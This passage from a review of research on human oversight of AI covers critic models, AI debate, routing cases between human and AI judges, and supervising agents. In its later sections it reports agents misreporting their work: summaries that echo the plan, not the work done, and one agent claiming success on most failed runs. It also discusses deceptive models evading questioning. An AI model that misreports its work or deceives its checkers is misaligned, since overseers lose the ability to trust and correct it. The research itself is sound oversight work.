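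In a third arrangement, reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft and edited it. These teams wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself but reported fewer that didn't exist. Reviewers often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped more by removing bad comments than by finding more bugs. Removing bad comments is useful, but it does little about the bugs that CriticGPT misses.

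### Debate between two models

A single critic can mislead a person who cannot check its claims. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate between two equally capable AI systems. Each argues for a different answer and attacks the other's case, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The proposal depends on lying convincingly being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, judges will side with the truth more often than not, even on questions they could not have answered themselves.

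Early experiments gave little support to the idea that debates help people judge answers. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to stand in for AI debaters. The writers read long stories and argued for a right or a wrong answer, supporting each argument with up to three short extracts. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All could look at the story, some also saw the extracts, and others saw both the extracts and the arguments.

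Judges were most accurate and fastest when they saw the extracts without the arguments. They took a median of 54 seconds, compared with 57 when the arguments were included and 69 with the story alone. Choosing good evidence therefore improved verification capacity, and adding the arguments gave no further benefit.

In this experiment, neither writer could reply to the other, which removed much of what is supposed to make debate work. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Judges did about equally well whether or not they saw any arguments.

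Later experiments were more favourable to debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) gave debaters a text that the judges could not read. Judges were more accurate after debates than after "consultancy", in which a single advisor argues for an assigned answer that is right in half the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also hid the text from the judges and used language models as debaters. Debate helped human judges substantially, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

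Persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy, where the advisor has no opponent. Judges agreed more often with more capable advisors and became less accurate, because half of the answers those advisors argued for were false. Debate reduces this danger by letting an equally persuasive opponent reply.

### An advisor that is right three times out of four

Real AI systems are seldom wrong half the time, and the people who check them know this. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies to test whether aids would still help people who expected the model to be right. The model answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly, and they told participants that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

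The questions were about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Each had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Participants gave a probability for each answer before receiving any help and again at the end, so Recchia and colleagues could separate what people already believed from what they took from the model.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. All could chat with a version of GPT-3.5, using tips from the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Half first read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer.

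Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting everything the model said. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that chance could explain. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, and they also made people less inclined to move towards its answer.

The published figures explain the four-point shortfall. Each participant faced one question on which the model was wrong, or 192 in all, and people got 72 of them right. For overall accuracy to be 71%, they must also have got about 100 questions wrong on which the model was right. In 40 of the 72 successes, people had caught the model in a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. In 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat, so not all the successes came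 from people detecting its error.

In the second study, people had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the internet for about 20 minutes without using other AI tools. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them test its answer. A typical one was about the exact meaning of a Lojban word that a translation depended on.

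Participants with the research questions scored 73% and those without them scored 74%. At 20 minutes a question, each person spent about 16 hours on research and scored roughly what they would have by accepting GPT-4's answers unread. The research questions made people less confident in GPT-4's correct answers but no more sceptical of its wrong ones. Poor guidance may partly explain this, because experts judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to help a non-expert.

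Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who verifies several of them may feel they have verified the conclusion. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

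Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer does harm, but the result raises the possibility that good researchers do better when they form a view before seeing the AI's answer.

### Debate when people start out wrong

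In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could overcome people's existing beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each subject, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and pairs of more specific ones. For example, a person who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

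Participants first chose between the general statements, which sorted them by whether they started out right or wrong. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. After that, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, participants instead questioned a single copy that argued for one assigned statement.

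The five experiments had 507 participants in total, but the main comparison is only between the 92 who read a debate and the 80 who questioned a single advisor.

| Method | General belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Single advisor | Right | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Single advisor | Wrong | 32 | 38% | 34% |

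Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with the single advisor. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched from right to wrong. After talking to the single advisor, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence with the single advisor nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, the largest increase in any condition with a single judge.

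The groups started at different levels, and the debate group had more room to improve. If debate only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, those who began at 20% would still have improved, because guesses are right half the time. But those who began at 62% should have got worse, and they rose to 70%. That increase is small enough to be chance, as is the nine-point difference between the final scores of the debate and single-advisor groups. There is good evidence that debate changes minds in the right direction, but only weak evidence that it leaves people able to judge such questions, because 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

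Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to those who were more confident. The combined verdicts were right 65% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for individuals after the debates in the same experiments, but they took three times the labour. When people discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy stayed at about 62% and they became more confident.

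Reading debates helped some AI judges and hurt others when they had no instructions about what to believe. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then helped some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did almost nothing for others. But these judges had instructions both to keep to an assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so their answers may partly reflect how they handled the conflicting instructions.

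People were less accurate judges than AI models, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. People improved more, but from a much lower starting point. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time without reading a debate, far more often than people who had read one. Anyone who wanted only the most accurate verdict on these questions would have done better to ask a capable model directly. Human judges still matter where nobody can be sure that the AI judge is honest.

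Debate has also helped people on more familiar subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues sorted judges by their prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues report that human judges gained less in that study than in their own, though the judges in Rahman's study also started from a higher level.

### Why the experiments disagree

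How much debate helps depends largely on whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, created this gap by hiding the text from the judge. Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, and they suggest that debate works best when it supplies missing information. This would explain why capable AI judges, which probably had most of the facts already, had less to gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

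The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues complicates this account. Those judges also lacked information, and the extracts gave them some, but seeing the arguments as well did not help them. Perhaps debates help mainly by bringing out facts, and the arguing itself helps little. Carro and colleagues did not include a group that saw the facts without the arguments, so their experiment cannot show whether this is true.

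A second reason is how often the advisor is wrong. If *a* is the share of its advice that is right, then

accuracy = (a × share of right advice accepted) + ((1 − a) × share of wrong advice rejected).

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people ended up right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right and 37.5% of those that it got wrong. Applying the same two rates to other advisors gives:

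| How often the advisor is right | Accuracy from accepting everything | Accuracy of the human judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% |

The same person appears to help in the first row and hurt in the last. The person would neither help nor hurt if the advisor were right about 68% of the time. People would probably defer more to an advisor they knew was right 95% of the time, so the last figure is too pessimistic, but by deferring more they would also catch fewer of its errors.

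The kind of error may also matter. In consultancy, an advisor assigned the wrong answer often has to argue against the one it would otherwise give. A model that is honestly mistaken doesn't have this handicap, so its errors may be harder to notice. A deceptive model might be even harder to catch, because questioning works largely by exposing contradictions, which a competent deceiver would avoid.

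The third reason is the choice of baseline. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with several kinds of consultancy, using a language model as the judge. On easier questions, the judge scored 82.5% with debate, 73.5% with a single advisor, and 82.2% with two advisors who each argued for a different answer and never replied to each other. Almost all of debate's advantage over a single advisor on those questions came from hearing both sides. On harder questions, the judge scored 65.7% with debate, 56.7% with one advisor and 62.0% with two, so the exchange of replies may have helped there.

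A more demanding baseline is "open consultancy", in which the advisor argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. This is much closer to what happens when someone reads an AI agent's report, and the person can score well by agreeing. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and an up-to-date model as the advisor in which any aid had beaten open consultancy. Carro and colleagues did not make this comparison, because their single advisor argued for an assigned statement and was wrong half the time.

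## What should a checker be shown, and which cases should reach a person?

An AI judge that reviews a piece of work produces a verdict, search results, quotations, reasoning and some measure of its confidence. A designer can show a checker all or only some of these. Most of the critics and debaters described so far told people what to conclude, but leaving the conclusion out may work better.

A designer can also choose which cases a person sees. *Routing*, which some papers call hybridisation, means sending each case to whichever judge, human or AI, is more likely to be right about it.

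### What earlier research suggested

When the AI is the better judge, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled give little reason to expect people with AI help to beat the AI alone. A common remedy is to have the AI explain itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) review research on this, including a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, and conclude that explanations and numerical confidence scores do not reliably help people trust an AI the right amount and can make over-reliance worse. Explanations that set out the case for more than one answer reduce over-reliance, but they also lead people to reject more correct advice.

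People over-rely on AI partly because checking its output takes effort. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies this research to AI models that audit software, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. On this view, people who accept bad advice are often making a reasonable bet that checking isn't worth the time.

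Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that "cognitive forcing" (designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept advice) reduced over-reliance on AI. One way to do this is to make people record a decision before they see the AI's, which also makes over-reliance easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes the usual measure, which is the number of cases in which a person's first judgement was right but wrong output from the machine overturned it.

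Many of these findings come from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identifies seven studies in which experts did tasks similar to their usual work. Those studies found much weaker automation bias or none. All the experiments that follow also included online workers, so professional checkers may do better.

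### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both design choices on one task, deciding whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was factually accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the right answer.

The AI judge, a version of Gemini trained for fact-checking, worked in five steps:

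1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for material on each claim.
3. It picked out short, word-for-word quotations as evidence.
4. It explained whether the evidence supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

Jain and colleagues ran the judge 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the judge's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict, which could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

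The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Raters recruited online, working alone and without help, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among about five of them was right 80.6% of the time. But the AI's lead came from the sentences where it was confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

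The gain follows from a simple formula:

gain over the AI alone = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them).

Here it is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. That is modest, but compared with having people judge every sentence, routing raised accuracy by almost nine points and cut the number of sentences they read by 85%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they scored it on, so the result is probably a little too high, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

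### Evidence without a verdict

The 280 doubtful sentences seem like poor candidates for AI help, because the AI was less accurate on them than the people it would be helping. Its search results might still be useful, even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Jain and colleagues recruited raters from the same pool as before and divided them into ten groups averaging 72 people, with first-round participants spread evenly across the groups. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table has individual raters' results for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

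| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Of the forms of help tested, only search results with selected quotations raised overall accuracy by more than chance could explain. The selection mattered, because raters who saw the search results without it scored just 68.7%. Showing raters two opposing sets of reasoning, a simple kind of debate, did not help either.

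Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow them. This helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters gave up correct judgements they would probably have reached by themselves. Every confidence score on these sentences was 62% or lower, not far from the 50% expected from guessing between two options, yet raters who saw a score beside the verdict still did worse on the AI's errors than raters with no help. A verdict shown by itself did no clear harm. Raters seem to have found it persuasive only when it came with some supporting material.

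Raters who saw only quotations had to work out for themselves what the evidence meant, which Jain and colleagues compare to cognitive forcing.

The table also shows why the best display depends on which cases people see. Adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence gained about 7 points when the AI was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the addition would be worthwhile only where the AI was right on more than about 74% of the cases people saw. Routing gives people the cases on which the AI is least reliable, so a display that works well across a whole workload may do harm once routing is in place. A designer should test the display and the routing together.

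Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgements were right. The bonus somewhat improved unassisted raters' performance on sentences that the AI got wrong. But on those sentences, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Lack of motivation therefore does not fully explain over-reliance among online workers.

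Every form of help also made raters slower. Raters who saw only search results took the longest, and quotations also added a lot of time. Each person could therefore check fewer sentences, which partly offset the gain in accuracy.

### After the raters had practised

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with more raters per sentence to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and sending those sentences to this group brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But the unassisted votes behind the 89.3% came from the first round, while people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join this one, so some of the difference may have come from practice.

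A third round supports that suspicion. By then, individual raters without help were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Using majority votes from this round, routing gave the following results:

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
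| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing with evidence had earlier raised accuracy 3.6 points above the AI's own. Practised raters now added 2.6 points without any help. The full display, with verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Practised raters had probably learned to find and weigh sources for themselves, so the quotations added little to what they would have found anyway. A wrong verdict could still lead them to abandon a good judgement, and they now made more good judgements on their own. However, this was not a controlled test of practice. The raters who kept returning may have been better than average from the start, and some had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

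An aid that helps newcomers may therefore need to change or disappear as they improve. A company that tested it once, on new staff, would not find this out.

### From fact-checking to harder tasks

Rishub Jain also led two follow-up projects, with mostly different colleagues and much less encouraging results. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. Xu and colleagues left one source out of the routing tests because the model had scored 98.3% on it, leaving people almost nothing to correct.

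On the 952 test questions that remained, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the majority vote of unassisted people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini, or about four questions. A study of this size would detect an effect this small only about one time in twenty, so the result is compatible with no gain.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limited how much any routing rule could improve accuracy. Finding those questions was the bigger problem. On the 122 test questions chosen for the model's low confidence, the model scored 37.7% and the majority vote of unassisted people scored 35.2%. Sending all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy, so the formula above gives a negative result. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from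 its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of help on the low-confidence questions. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers, which a designer could have got by using the model alone.

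In the other, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, flagged those on which it had low confidence for a person to answer, and then assembled a final answer. This helped with factual searches and long stories, where the parts were separate. On deception, none of the 17 final answers was right. The model had divided up the subject of the conversation instead of the question about it. Given a suspicious exchange about gardening, for example, it would produce smaller questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the assistant was acting deceptively.

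### Opportunity and risk

Overall accuracy can hide a loss of the judgements people are needed for. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, therefore measured two quantities separately. *Opportunity* is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong, so using the human's answer would correct an error. *Risk* is the share on which the reverse is true, so using the human's answer would introduce one. A perfect router would use the human's answer in every opportunity case and the AI's in every risk case. Its accuracy would exceed that of the better judge by the smaller of the two shares.

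Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items relevant to AI safety. The items included possibly unsafe plans for household robots, messages in which an AI assistant might be lying, and records of agents that might be sabotaging their task. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. The candidates came in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage raters from simply taking the favourite. Per 1,000 items, the results come to:

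| | No help | Three candidates shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only the human right (opportunity) | 127 | about 71 |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |
| **Human right in total** | **625** | **617** |
| **Right with a perfect router** | **780** | **about 724** |

The total number of correct human answers fell only slightly, from 625 to 617, but people corrected about 71 of the AI's 347 errors instead of 127. They made up most of the loss on items the AI already got right, where an extra correct human answer adds nothing. So the maximum number of items any router could get right fell by about 56.

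The other form of help used Google's Gemini in a revised version of splitting the task into smaller questions. Correct human answers rose from 625 to 645, but the number of Gemini's errors that people corrected fell from 132 to about 80. Judged only by the total, the aid would have looked like an improvement. Gemini had already answered most of the smaller questions, including 96% of those for a set of questions about culture, where people were mainly reviewing its work.

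Raters still tended to follow Sonnet's top candidate when the candidates were listed in random order. In the lie-detection task, when the top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Sonnet's rationales may have swayed them. In one case from another task, raters had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The preferred reply ended with a question about a film, which Sonnet called out of place in its rationale. All three unassisted raters chose the preferred reply, but all three who saw Sonnet's candidates chose the other one.

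With the three candidates, raters caught 81.2% of the unsafe robot plans, down from 89.7%, but they also wrongly rejected fewer safe ones. They had become less inclined to object, which is dangerous in someone whose job is to stop harmful actions.

Different people worked in each condition on a given task, and the records do not establish that they were assigned at random, so the raters with help may have differed from those without it. "AI wrong" also refers to the answer that a model gave when tested alone, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On two of the eight sets of items, the models could search the web when tested but not when helping raters. On one of these, a set of factual questions, the three candidates cut people's accuracy by 26 points, perhaps because the advice was much worse than the model's usual work. A randomised trial that used the same answers to test the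 model and to advise raters would show how much of the lost opportunity the displays caused.

Both displays did help on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, raising accuracy by more than 30 points. Unassisted people had done very poorly on that task, so they had fewer correct judgements that the displays could make wrong.

### Why routers missed the corrections

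People working without help could have corrected many of the AI's errors, but Shi and colleagues could not find a reliable rule for when to use the human answer. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and group of raters. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better judge alone.

A router needs a signal that differs between right and wrong answers. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That signal is often too weak to justify overruling a judge who is right two times out of three. Adjusting the scores so that "80% confident" meant right 80% of the time did not solve the problem, because it did not make the scores much better at separating right answers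 from wrong ones.

Confident errors were the most troubling. On the unsafe robot plans, one routing rule missed 39 useful human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer in all five of its attempts. Several different rules missed the same corrections. Three of them together missed about 59% of the available human corrections in the robot, deception and sabotage tasks, compared with 3 or 4% elsewhere. Routing by confidence was therefore least useful in the tasks that most resemble safety oversight.

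Some of the apparent human advantage may come from people being more cautious. On one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 unsafe tasks that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused 1 that people accepted. Where people are just more willing to refuse, a developer could get part of the same benefit by making the AI more cautious, without hiring anyone.

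A less accurate judge can be the more useful partner if it makes mistakes on different cases. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with people's. On seven of the eight sets of items, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall.

That advantage depends partly on which tasks Shi and colleagues chose. They kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several on which it scored close to perfect, including one about finding hidden back doors in code. The opportunity of 127 items per 1,000 therefore applies to tasks that are still hard for AI models, not to oversight in general.

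### Keeping the person's first answer

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is one way to protect their corrections. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this method on questions that the AI answers confidently but wrongly. Deciding first makes people think and leaves a record of what they believed before the AI could influence them. If someone is right at first and then changes their mind, a supervisor can still see the first answer.

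The figures for unassisted raters suggest how useful that record could be. People and Sonnet disagree on at least 282 of 1,000 items, since only people get 127 right and only Sonnet gets 155 right. Finding these disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers. If an expert settled all of them correctly, the number of right answers would rise from Sonnet's 653 to 780. Always siding with the person would lower it to 625.

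This takes a lot of work, because people have to judge all 1,000 items without help, and an expert then has to review more than a quarter of them. It also doesn't catch errors that both judges make in the same way. Asking for first answers only on a sample, or only on actions that would be hard to reverse, would save time but find fewer disagreements. A middle course between deciding alone and seeing a verdict is to show people the evidence, ask for a decision, and then reveal the verdict. Jain and colleagues did not try that sequence, but their results make it worth testing.

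### Rejecting advice that is right

People can waste a good AI judge by relying on it too little, as well as waste their own good judgment by relying on it too much. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts produced both faults. Raters who saw them still gave a wrong answer on about 14% of the doubtful sentences that the AI had judged correctly.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found much more under-reliance in lie detection. Their 373 participants read short accounts of events such as car accidents and hospital stays, and judged whether each account was true. A slider showed the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, with positions nearer the ends meaning greater confidence. Loconte and colleagues invented the verdicts so that 89% were right for some participants and 54% for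 others.

They scored performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen true account as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The score is not the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Version of the detector | Detector alone | People who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right 89% of the time | 0.90 | 0.76 |
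| Right 54% of the time | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People who saw the better detector did far better than guessing, but they lost much of the accuracy it offered. The small difference with the weaker detector could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which an algorithm was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

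Participants resisted accusations of lying most. With the better detector, they moved its "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards "truth" on a 100-point scale, but moved its "truth" verdicts only about 3 points towards "lie". They departed further from accusations made with more confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default, dislike calling someone a liar, and overrate their own ability to spot lies. Consistent with the last explanation, participants who thought they were better than the algorithm departed from it more.

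Simple arithmetic may account for part of this. Someone who believes most accounts and pays little attention to the detector's confidence will disagree most with its most confident accusations, even without particularly disliking them. The stakes were also low, and nobody suffered from a wrong verdict. But a similar reluctance could matter in AI oversight, where a monitor's most important message is often that an agent has done something wrong.

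The contrast with fact-checking probably has much to do with what people could see. Loconte and colleagues' participants saw a position on a slider, which gave them nothing to check. People are barely better than chance at spotting lies without special methods, so most of the participants' changes to the better detector's verdicts were likely to be for the worse. Jain and colleagues' raters saw reasoning that made wrong verdicts look sound. Neither display helped people tell which verdicts to trust.

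Seeing an AI make mistakes may correct this only slowly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rates, those chances would be worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents.

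Bids therefore moved in the right direction, but by 6 cents when the value changed by 20. People who had seen the most reliable tool undervalued it the most. They may have doubted their ability to write a good instruction for it. A bid also measures willingness to use a tool rather than skill at checking its work. A checker who adjusted this little would trust an agent that fails half the time almost as much as one that fails one time in ten.

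## Do better interfaces help people supervise agents at work?

Most of the people in the experiments so far judged one answer at a time. Someone supervising an agent has to judge a whole process, often while it is still under way. An early mistake can spoil everything the agent builds on it, and some actions can't be undone. Many supervisors are also busy with other work. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and checks on them only when needed.

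### What an agent's report leaves out

A supervisor who returns to a finished task usually starts with the agent's own summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with automatic logs of coding agents' actions in thousands of sessions with real developers. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the summary could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name the kinds of action. Summaries of sessions that later needed human correction were just as incomplete as the rest.

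A good summary leaves out most of the work, because supervisors don't need to hear about every file the agent opened. Only 0.3% of the 355,942 actions in the logs matched patterns for commands that are hard to reverse, so an average over all actions is little help in judging whether the summaries mentioned those. A more troubling finding is that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their summaries resembled the plan instead of the work. A supervisor who compared the summary with the plan might find that they agreed, even though the agent had done something else.

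Agents also report success when they have failed. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that one agent ended 90% of its failed runs by claiming success and none by admitting failure.

Using another AI model to check the claims in agents' summaries may not solve this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried this on a sample of 99 claims. The model classed 66 as supported by the log, but a human reader found support for only 36. Because of this gap, the researchers drew no conclusion about how often the summaries were false.

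### What an interface can add

Interfaces can give supervisors better information than a summary, and more ways to step in. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that browses the web, has many of the features in the table. In the examples, a user has asked an agent to buy museum tickets.

| Feature | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | Correct a misunderstanding before work starts | The user tells the agent to buy only from the museum's own website |
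| Approval request | Stop a costly or irreversible action | The agent waits for permission to pay |
| Takeover | Let a person do a step that the agent is getting wrong | The user picks the date, then hands back control |
| Summary | Save the user from reading the whole trace | The user reads three sentences instead of fifty steps |
| Link to evidence | Make a claim quick to verify | The user clicks on the price and sees the page it came from |
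| Stated assumptions | Reveal choices that the user never made | The agent notes that it assumed nobody qualifies for a discount |
| Batch review | Let the user judge related actions together | The user reviews tickets for three museums at once |

Designers disagree about how much of an agent's activity a person should see. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking the user for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes grouping actions by the user's goals instead of listing them in order, and showing what happened with screenshots or short video replays.

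### How developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers supervised the agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning the work with them, watching them work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched, because most had split their work into small tasks that an agent could finish quickly, so they waited and looked at the result. One developer tried to redirect an agent partway through, but it didn't correct course, and the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

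Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code themselves. Each correction also created more to review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the program while fixing the first problem. To save time, the developers took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They accepted code because it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
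- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier, after deciding that every line "looked legit".

The findings on agents' summaries weaken the case for the first shortcut, because agents depart from their plans. Another developer gave two agents the same instructions and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weak reassurance if both agents tend to make the same mistakes, as the models in Shi and colleagues' experiment often did.

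Interviews can reveal these habits but can't measure how many errors developers miss because of them. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now take on much longer tasks than they did then, so not watching them work may be riskier.

### Three attempts at a better trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

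In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in only one of nine completed attempts, but working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of those attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

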